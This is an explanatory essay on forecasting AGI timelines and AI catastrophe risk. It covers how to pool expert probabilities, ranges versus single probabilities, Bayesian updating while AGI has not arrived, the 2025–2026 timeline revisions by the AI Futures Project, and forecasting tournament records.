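| Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2027 | 2030 | 90% some time after 2050 |
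| Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 | 2034 | 75% by 2045 |
| Ord | AI could take over and is doubling the rate of progress | 10% by 2029 | 2038 | 90% by 2126 |
| LEAP experts | AI meets the panel's definition of AGI | 20% by 2039 | about 2057 | 60% by 2065 |

Part of the gap between 2030 and 2057 comes from the definitions. The panel's definition has a cost limit and covers every non-physical occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate could delay the event for years. A forecaster should settle on one event before combining estimates.

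Strictly, the panel forecast whether more than half of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal objected to an earlier question that also asked members to predict the panel's later judgement. Suppose someone gives rapid AI progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would call progress rapid 90% of the time if it were rapid and 20% of the time if it were not. She should then forecast a 36% chance (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2) that the panel will call progress rapid, well above her 23% for rapid progress itself. The institute's researchers corrected their wording but defended this kind of question because they can score the answers later.

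The same problem matters less for AGI. If an expert gives AGI an 80% chance and expects the panel to judge correctly 95% of the time, whether or not AGI arrives, she should answer 77%. The problem may affect the dates more, since panel members could take several years to agree that a system qualifies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's reports on the next two survey waves give no new AGI dates. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the wave that ended on 10 June, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the one that ended on 7 July. There is some reason to move the spring dates earlier, because experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months that Todd (2026) reviewed in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

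### Combining two probabilities

Suppose two experts forecast the same event, AGI by 2040 under the panel's definition, and one gives 70% while the other gives 10%. The plain average is 40%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root:

70% = odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33

10% = odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11

√(2.33 × 0.11) = 0.51

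0.51 ÷ (1 + 0.51) = 34%

The right pooling rule depends on why the experts disagree. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out the conditions under which each common rule gives the correct probability, and check them in simulations where that probability is known. Averaging is correct when the experts make different assumptions, one of which is true, and nobody knows which. For example, the first expert's 70% may assume that today's methods can reach AGI, while the second expert's 10% assumes that they cannot. If the forecaster thinks the two assumptions are equally likely, her forecast should be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40%. If she thinks the second is three times as likely as the first, it should be 25%.

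The geometric mean suits cases where both experts judge the same evidence, each with some error. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as averaging the experts' judgments of how strongly that evidence points toward or away from an outcome.

Neither rule is right if the experts hold separate pieces of evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Two people each see a different toss, and both see heads. Each should put the chance of heads on another toss at 2/3, so their average is also 2/3. But together they have seen two heads, which justifies 3/4. Forecasters therefore sometimes push a pooled forecast further from its starting point, which is called extremising. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

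If the evidence really is separate, the forecaster can combine the likelihood ratios. She multiplies the two experts' odds and then divides by the odds they both started from, because each expert has already included those once. The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Method | Result for 70% and 10% |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 40% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 34% |
| Separate evidence, both started at 50% | 21% |
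| Separate evidence, both started at 20% | 51% |
| Separate evidence, both started at 10% | 70% |

In the last row, the expert who started at 10% and is still at 10% has learned nothing either way, so the combined forecast depends on the other expert's evidence. The last three rows are risky to use for AI experts, because they read many of the same papers and often defer to one another.

For forecasts of 70% and 10%, the average and the geometric mean of the odds differ by only six points, but the gap is proportionally much larger when one expert gives a tiny probability. In the institute's study, the median sceptic ended at 0.12% for existential catastrophe from AI and the median concerned participant at 20%. The average of these is 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. If the sceptic had said 0.012%, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.5%.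 *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this sensitivity in favour of the geometric mean, because an expert who gives a very low probability may know something. Studies cited in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) also found that the geometric mean performed well on real forecasts.

The same sensitivity can be dangerous. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing today and another gives it one chance in a trillion, the geometric mean is about one in a million, which sounds safe. But few people would drive across, because the first engineer might be right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average for someone who trusts the experts in general but cannot tell which one to believe.

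For catastrophe from AI, the case for the average is stronger. The sceptics and the concerned participants had read much the same material and disagreed mainly about what kind of world they live in. Their disagreement is more like not knowing which engineer to believe than like having two slightly inaccurate readings of one instrument. But one alarmed expert out of two can keep the average at 10%, however much the other knows.

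For dates, it is also safer to average experts' whole distributions than their medians. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and 90% by 2040, while another gives 10% by 2030, 20% by 2040 and 50% by 2060. Their medians, 2030 and 2060, average to 2045. Averaging their probabilities year by year gives 30% by 2030 and 55% by 2040, so the combined median falls before 2040. The 2045 estimate is too late, and it leaves out the 30% chance of AGI by 2030. Medians omit each expert's own uncertainty, and averaging them also discards the disagreement between experts.

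### One probability or a range

Some philosophers and statisticians think a forecaster should not always settle on one number. On their view, called imprecise probability, her belief can be a range such as 10% to 70%, or more exactly a set of probability distributions that all fit her evidence. One way to find the range is to look at which bets she would accept. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. She would buy the ticket for 1 cent and sell it for 10 cents but do neither at prices in between, so her range is 1% to 10%.

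The main reason to give a range is that a single number doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Irving's 50% is the middle of a range from 10% to 90%, but on its own it looks as firm as the 50% for a fair coin. There is also more than one way to calculate the middle. For a range of 1% to 25%, the plain midpoint is 13%, but the midpoint on the log-odds scale is 5.5%, and the evidence does not favour one over the other.

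People who prefer single probabilities reply that a forecaster doesn't need a range to distinguish a 50% forecast about AI from a 50% forecast for a fair coin. She can state her 50% and add how much she expects new evidence to change it. A thousand more tosses would hardly change anyone's forecast for a coin known to be fair, while one good experiment might change a forecast about AI a great deal.

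They also object that ranges may barely narrow as evidence comes in. In a range from 10% to 90%, the odds are 1 to 9 at the bottom and 9 to 1 at the top, which is 81 times as high. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 multiplies both odds by 9, so the range becomes 50% to 98.8%, and the top odds are still 81 times the bottom odds. To get a range less than ten percentage points wide, she would need a likelihood ratio of about 81, which would give her 90% to 99.9%. A range from 0% to 100% would never narrow.

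This calculation assumes that every distribution in the set gives the evidence the same likelihood ratio. Defenders of ranges can drop that assumption, and they can discard distributions that gave a very low probability to what happened. Discarding distributions narrows the range, but the forecaster has to choose a cutoff, which may be as arbitrary as picking one number at the start. Defenders can also accept the slow narrowing, because a wide range is a correct description when the evidence has not settled the question.

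A range of probabilities can also leave a choice undecided. Suppose a licensing rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a $10 billion loss if a particular danger is real. The rule is worth its cost if the danger has more than a 10% chance of being real, so a ministry whose range is 2% to 25% can't tell from that range whether to adopt the rule.

The philosopher Adam Elga made this objection more precise in 2010 with a pair of bets. Suppose someone gives a range of 10% to 80% for the probability of AGI by 2040. On the first bet, she wins $15 if AGI has not arrived by then and loses $10 if it has, so the bet is good if the probability is below 60%. On the second, she wins $15 if AGI has arrived and loses $10 if it has not, so the bet is good if the probability is above 40%. Her range allows her to refuse both, yet taking both would earn her $5 whether or not AGI arrived. If she had a single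 probability, she would accept at least one.

Her defenders answer that she should compare whole plans. Every probability in her range favours taking both bets over taking neither, so she has a clear reason to take both if she knows that both are coming. That helps a government less, because it usually makes one decision without knowing the next. For the licensing rule, the ministry could add a tie-breaking principle, such as preferring the option that is easier to reverse. It could also use the lack of an answer to identify which rules need further debate. A rule worth adopting at any probability above 1% would pass across the ministry's whole range, and one worth adopting only above 40% would fail across it, which leaves only the cases in between.

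A range is more useful when the forecaster explains which conditions would lead her to choose the low or high end. LEAP's ninth wave asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and a 10% chance if it was rapid. A minister can do more with those two figures than with "2% to 10%", because she can watch how fast AI is progressing.

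### Whether risk estimates can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to both the 2% and the 10%. They argue that without past cases or a trusted theory, only forecasters' judgement remains, and nobody can check whether that judgement is any good on this kind of question.

Even 100 questions about rare disasters may not show which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. The first forecaster's estimates implied a 37% chance of that result, and the second's implied a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio is only about 2.5, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of ten. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 330 such questions without a disaster, and nobody has 330 comparable cases for AI.

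A good record on other questions is only a partial guide to whose forecast to trust. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people forecast AI capabilities well by taking steady trends seriously, but did much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how governments and companies respond, so success in predicting what models can do is weak evidence that a forecaster's estimate of the risk is accurate.

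Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research. And they worry that multiplying a small, unreliable probability by an enormous loss can make almost any restriction seem worthwhile.

One answer is that a government relies on a probability whether or not it acts. If a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units, rejecting it as too expensive makes sense only if the chance of that loss is below 1%. Leaving AI alone therefore depends on an estimate as unreliable as the one behind a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a ban needs stronger justification because only the ban restricts people's freedom, but that does not show that the risk is low.

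In Ord's example, a mayor hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. She cannot carry on as if it won't erupt just because experts also find that outcome credible. Uncertainty about AI is likewise no excuse for assuming the convenient outcome. But geologists have records and theory that AI forecasters lack.

Sarma and colleagues offer a better comparison with defence planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The planners ask whether such a war is plausible, how serious it would be and whether they are ready. The same reasoning justifies making plans and keeping options open. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of it, since they favour policies that would help even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible.

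The dispute matters most for expensive measures. A reporting rule might be justified if the risk is above 0.01%. The sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned participants' 20% both exceed that, so the ministry can adopt the rule without knowing which group is right. A long ban on training larger models might be justified only above 5%. The plain average of the two groups' forecasts, 10%, would justify the ban, but the geometric mean of their odds, equivalent to 1.7%, would not. A minister could get either answer by choosing the formula, and neither formula has a track record on questions like this one.

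## Updating while the predicted event has not happened

A forecast needs revising even while the predicted event has not happened. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040 and reaches 2035 without it should usually lower that probability, because most of the time she allowed has passed. She may need to raise or lower her estimate for the coming year, depending on how she originally spread her probability over the years.

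### Searching a desk

A puzzle about a lost letter in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) shows how the two chances can move in opposite directions. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and somewhere else 20% of the time. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. Someone opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing.

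A student in Jerusalem found the easiest solution, which was to picture ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers and two outside the desk. Each empty drawer removes one place and leaves the others equally likely. After seven empty drawers, three places remain, and only one is a drawer.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the next drawer | Chance that it is in the desk at all |
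|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

For a desk with n drawers, a starting probability L that the letter is inside and i empty drawers so far, the formulas are:

chance for the next drawer = L ÷ (n − iL)

chance that the letter is in the desk = (n − i) × L ÷ (n − iL)

Most people get this problem wrong. Falk and her colleagues gave it to 61 American students, along with a matching one about waiting for a late bus that may have stopped running. Only 12 saw that the chance for the next drawer or the next few minutes rises while the overall chance falls, and nobody got all the numbers right on either problem. The most common mistake was to hold one of the numbers fixed. Some students kept the overall chance for the desk at 80% no matter how many drawers were empty, and others kept the chance for each drawer at 10%.

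The researchers then redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and a third of a new group of 54 solved the desk problem. None of the 54 could then solve the bus problem, although it has the same structure.

People forecasting AI can make both mistakes. Someone who in 2035 still gives AGI an 80% chance by 2040, only because she said so in 2026, is treating the desk as 80% likely to hold the letter however many drawers have been searched. Someone who gives every year a 10% chance, whatever happened in earlier years, is keeping the chance for each unopened drawer fixed at 10%.

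The rising chance for the next drawer also means that people can reasonably keep searching while they lose confidence that they will succeed. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who chooses among several projects, at most one of which can succeed. They show that if the search is worth starting, she should continue until she succeeds, even though she may never do so. In the desk example, if a 10% chance of finding the letter justified opening the first drawer, an 11% chance justifies opening the second. So when a company keeps funding a line of AI research after years of failure, outsiders can't infer that it has become more confident that the approach will work.

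### When there is no last drawer

Unlike the desk, which has a last drawer, AGI has no last possible year. For such events, forecasters often use a hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. If a forecaster were certain that the hazard rate was 20% every year, she would learn nothing from a year without AGI, and her median would always be about three years away. She could repeat that forecast for a decade without contradicting herself. But at that rate, the chance of a decade without AGI was only 11%, so getting through one should make her doubt the 20%.

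Usually she is unsure of the hazard from the start. Suppose she gives equal weight to a fast hypothesis, with a 20% hazard, and a slow one, with a 1% hazard. Her chance for the first year is the average, 10.5%. Five years without the event have a probability of 0.8⁵, or 0.328, if the fast hypothesis is right and 0.99⁵, or 0.951, if the slow one is. Since she gave the two equal weight, Bayes' rule reduces to:

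weight on the fast hypothesis = 0.328 ÷ (0.328 + 0.951) = 0.26

chance for the next year = 0.26 × 20% + 0.74 × 1% = 5.9%

| Years without the event | Weight on the fast hypothesis | Chance for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 45% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 26% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.0% |

In this case, the chance that the event happens in the next year falls, because the forecaster is learning that the event is probably rarer than she thought. In the desk example, the chance of success in the next drawer rose because the searcher was using up a fixed number of drawers.

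Many AI forecasts combine the two patterns. When Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential terms, AI that matches top experts had a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after that. If the current term ended without it and Kokotajlo learned nothing else, his chance for the next term would rise to 35 ÷ 72, or 49%. If that term also passed, his chance for the following one would be lower, at 13 ÷ 37, or 35%. Kokotajlo has since changed this forecast, but the calculation works for any distribution with a peak. People should expect the event more strongly as the peak approaches and less strongly after it passes.

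A single uneventful year is weak evidence. In the two-hazard example, its likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or 0.81. One test result that is five times as probable on the fast hypothesis as on the slow one would outweigh seven such years. The ratio is even closer to 1 for a forecaster who thought AGI nearly impossible before 2028, because she already expected 2025 and 2026 to pass without it.

### Laplace's rule and Davidson's priors

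Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, gives the chance that something will happen on the next trial, assuming that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the first trial. If it has happened s times in n trials, the chance is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For something that has never happened, that is 1 ÷ (n + 2), or 14% after five trials and 1.4% after 70.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, adapted this rule to AGI. He asked what probability someone should give if she knew roughly what kind of goal AGI was and how long people had been pursuing it, but nothing about how close they seemed. He called the result a semi-informative prior. The count starts in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Laplace's own rule would have given that field a 50% chance of success in its first year, which is absurd,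 so Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious research goals and settled on about 1 in 300. After n failed years the chance for the next year is then:

1 ÷ (300 + n)

At the end of 2020, after 64 failures, this gave a probability of 1 in 364 for the following year and about 4% by the end of 2036. Davidson also tried counting trials by the amount of research or computing power instead of by years. Both had been growing quickly, so a recent year counted as many more trials than a year in the 1960s. His central estimate, which drew on all these methods, was about 8% by 2036, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

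These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The version that counts years would put the chance of AGI in 2027 at about 0.3%, because it counts 2026 as one more failure and ignores everything people built that year. People who can see how many spans a bridge is missing use that to estimate when it will open, rather than counting the years without a bridge. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AGI was so that people could start from his estimate and add that evidence themselves.

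Counting years is even less useful for estimating catastrophic risk. No AI catastrophe has occurred since 1956, but for nearly all that time no AI system could have caused one, so those years provide no evidence that systems capable of causing one are safe.

### Why a forecaster cannot expect to move one way

Suppose the forecaster with two hazards is asked for the chance that the event will happen within ten years. She calculates 49.4%. A year later, one of two things will be true. There is a 10.5% chance that the event has happened, which would take her forecast to 100%. Otherwise she has lost a year and some of her confidence in the fast hypothesis, and her forecast for the same deadline drops to 43.5%. As with the cruxes, her possible later forecasts average out to her present one:

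0.105 × 100% + 0.895 × 43.5% = 49.4%

So she can be almost 90% sure that her forecast will fall, even though the average change she expects is zero. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and *Divisible Updating*, a paper in economic theory, lists it among the standard features of Bayesian beliefs. If a forecaster thinks, "I'll probably give AGI by 2030 a much higher chance after next year's models come out," but sees no offsetting chance of disappointment, she should raise her forecast today.

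The rule applies to the probability that a fixed event happens by a fixed date, but not to the median date, which can move later predictably. If an event that has not yet happened always has a 20% chance of happening in the next year, the median moves one year later for every year that passes without it. A forecaster may therefore give a later median only because time has passed without the event, though people sometimes treat the change as an admission of error.

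### Measuring how much a forecast moves

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this idea into a test. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and it is zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. For a coherent forecaster the two must match on average:

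expected movement in squared terms = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The forecaster with the self-copying crux can check this. She is at 10%, with a 20% chance of rising to 26% and an 80% chance of falling to 6%. Her expected squared movement is 0.2 × 0.16² + 0.8 × 0.04², or 0.0064. Her uncertainty is 0.09 today and will average 0.0836 once she learns the answer, which is also an expected fall of 0.0064.

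Now take someone whose forecast goes from 20% to 50%, then to 30%, 60% and 40%. The movement is:

0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.26

Her initial uncertainty was 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Her total movement on a question that starts at 20%, including the final move to the answer, should equal 0.16 on average. She has already moved by 0.26, and at 40% she is less certain than when she started. The answer will add another 0.36 if it is yes and 0.16 if it is no.

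A coherent forecaster could follow this path, even though it looks like overreaction to each piece of news. The four steps need likelihood ratios of 4, 0.43, 3.5 and 0.44, which could easily come from an encouraging experiment, a failed attempt to repeat it, a better experiment and a second disappointment. The test constrains only the average movement. But if she forecast 100 unrelated questions, all starting at 20%, and her movement averaged 0.26, bad luck would be a poor explanation. She would be reacting too strongly to news, or to things that were not news.

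Too little movement on average is also a warning sign, since it suggests that someone becomes confident without enough evidence.

Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied this test to a national survey of what workers expected to earn and found more than five times as much movement as the fall in uncertainty justified. Careless answers inflate the figure. For example, a worker whose real opinion stays at 20% but who answers 15% and 25% in alternate months adds 0.01 of movement every month. However, Brown and Chan's simulations suggest that such errors are unlikely to explain all of the excess.

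A second pattern may matter more for AI. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. AI forecasters get weak evidence almost every week, from new models, benchmark scores and remarks by company executives. If they follow the same pattern, their forecasts will change too much in response to ordinary news and too little when an important result arrives.

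### Timelines from 2023 to early 2026

People who repeatedly publish dates for AGI mostly moved them earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Because these forecasters were following the same news and often each other, their revisions are closer to one series of forecasts than to a hundred independent ones. One series is too little evidence to establish whether the reversals were overreactions.

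The evidence people cited when they changed their forecasts is more useful to examine, but the record of it is thinnest for the first period. Between 2022 and 2023, the survey median for the full automation of labour fell by 48 years, and ChatGPT came out in between. Its release is a plausible cause, but the median doesn't show why respondents gave earlier dates, and it can also shift because different people answered.

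Forecast changes in 2025 are better documented, especially those by the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, a co-author, says that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. That median had already moved later by the time they published. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A distribution with a long tail of late dates has its peak before its median, so some of the apparent shift to later dates came from readers learning what the original forecast had been.

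The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, released at the end of December 2025, then put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to help less with research before that point. This was mostly a revised judgement about how progress works. Kokotajlo also observed that events seemed to be running somewhat slower than the scenario, and he put his own date at around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*.

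Some critics concluded much more from this than it justified. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-time sceptic of current AI methods, announced that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term and never had been. A median of 2030 doesn't imply that. Kokotajlo's forecast, which Ord reported in 2026 after this lengthening, still gave 28% to that term.

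Evidence from 2025 could also change the probabilities of near and distant dates in opposite directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the following two years. But the length of software tasks that models could complete had kept growing on trend or slightly above it. The post cited this as evidence that fairly fast progress would last and that AI had not begun to level off soon after GPT-4. A forecaster who accepted both points might lower her probability for 2026 and raise it for 2032, and her median alone would not show both changes.

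The forecasts changed direction again in early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the group added two ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI was speeding up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The new methods roughly agreed with the old one, and the dates hardly changed.

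### The revisions of November 2026

The largest move followed METR's report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks investigating research inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

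Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's new forecasts. They focus on when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. In August, the earliest forecast was Kokotajlo's, which gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues now all think it will probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

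| Date of revision | Event | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | AI expected to speed up research less before that point |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 | New evidence since December |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland's median from about 2030 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

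This table lacks the data for the movement test, which requires the probability of one event by one date. The group has mostly published medians for events whose definitions changed over time.

The November revision has the clearest evidence, because the group's model already implied a probability for what METR found. Lifland and colleagues read the report as implying that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in the August model.

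They used this surprise in two ways. First, they ran the old model's simulated futures and kept only those that matched METR's estimate, which amounts to applying Bayes' rule by elimination. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. But fewer than 4 in 100 futures remained, so that date depends on unusual results from a model that had just failed a test. The date moved later again when they also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Second, they set most of the model aside and extended recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated. Those estimates ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028.

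How much a forecaster should update depends heavily on how much she trusts the report. Suppose she gave a 20% weight to a fast model, under which a speed-up like this had a 30% chance, and an 80% weight to a slow model, under which it had a 4% chance. If she takes the finding as certain, the likelihood ratio is 7.5 and her weight on the fast model rises to 65%. If she thinks METR had a 10% chance of reporting such a speed-up when there was none, the probability of the report is 37% under the fast model and 13.6% under the slow one. The likelihood ratio is then only 2.7, and her weight on the fast model rises to 40%.

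Outsiders have some reason for that caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this material could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) offers a partial check using only public information. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full report. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and she estimates two to three times as fast. If computing power for experiments matters as much as researchers' labour, that labour must speed up by the square of this figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as people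 use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to around ten times. Anthropic staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

The two numbers agree well, but the second is weak support because programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. Cotra also calls her estimate very uncertain.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many people updated too late. He thinks anyone making a major update because of METR's report had probably made a mistake earlier, since the AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. He is right that a forecaster who could predict METR's finding should have updated before METR published it. But a large update is not in itself a sign of error, because a coherent forecaster will sometimes see a result she had given a 4% chance, and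 she should then change her forecast a lot. Whether this result was predictable depends on how much weight company statements deserved before an outsider had checked them.

Mowshowitz also worries about people overreacting in the other direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against plans that fail if one takes longer to arrive.

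The strongest contrary evidence comes from AI's performance in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's measurements would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published figures in the same detail, so his findings and METR's could both be accurate. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, but a superhuman AI researcher would also have to do the untidy work that Naam describes. If AI is improving at that work as slowly at Anthropic as his figures suggest it is at OpenAI, forecasts for 2027 based on benchmark trends are too early.

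## What resolved AI questions reveal about forecasters

Many AI forecasters have also answered questions that have since been resolved. If accuracy on those questions carried over to the open ones, a minister choosing between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2057 could side with the forecaster who had the better record. So far, past records have helped correct forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but they have given researchers little help in deciding whose estimate of the danger to trust.

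### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some due to resolve within a few years and others about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

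By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute graded the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table, based on the institute's summary *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to four results that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
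|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A good forecaster will sometimes see a result she thought unlikely, but four in a row are harder to attribute to bad luck. These four results were not independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four scores together. If one surprise explains them all, they are closer to a single test, with a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4 in favour of the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If they had been independent, the combined ratio would have been about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7).

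The experts' advantage on AI disappeared when the institute averaged over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. The advantage disappeared partly because domain experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in these climate technologies.

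Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

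That result is weaker support for extrapolating AI trends than it looks. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. Someone who predicts every year that no country will use a nuclear weapon will have an excellent record but will fail to predict an attack if one comes.

The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

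This could mean that skill on short-term questions is unrelated to skill on long-term ones, but the tournament can't establish that, because the participants differed little in accuracy and 38 questions would not reliably reveal a modest connection. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The institute has a similar plan for LEAP, its expert panel. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, it says it wants to find the members who were most accurate about coding benchmarks and see what they believe about other topics.

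### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely forecast benchmark scores more accurately. The AI Digest, a website about AI, asked 421 of its readers and followers to forecast how AI would develop during 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, analysed the answers. Half the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last column below shows the actual rise in each score divided by the rise the median respondent expected, so a figure above 1 means progress was faster than forecast.

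| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
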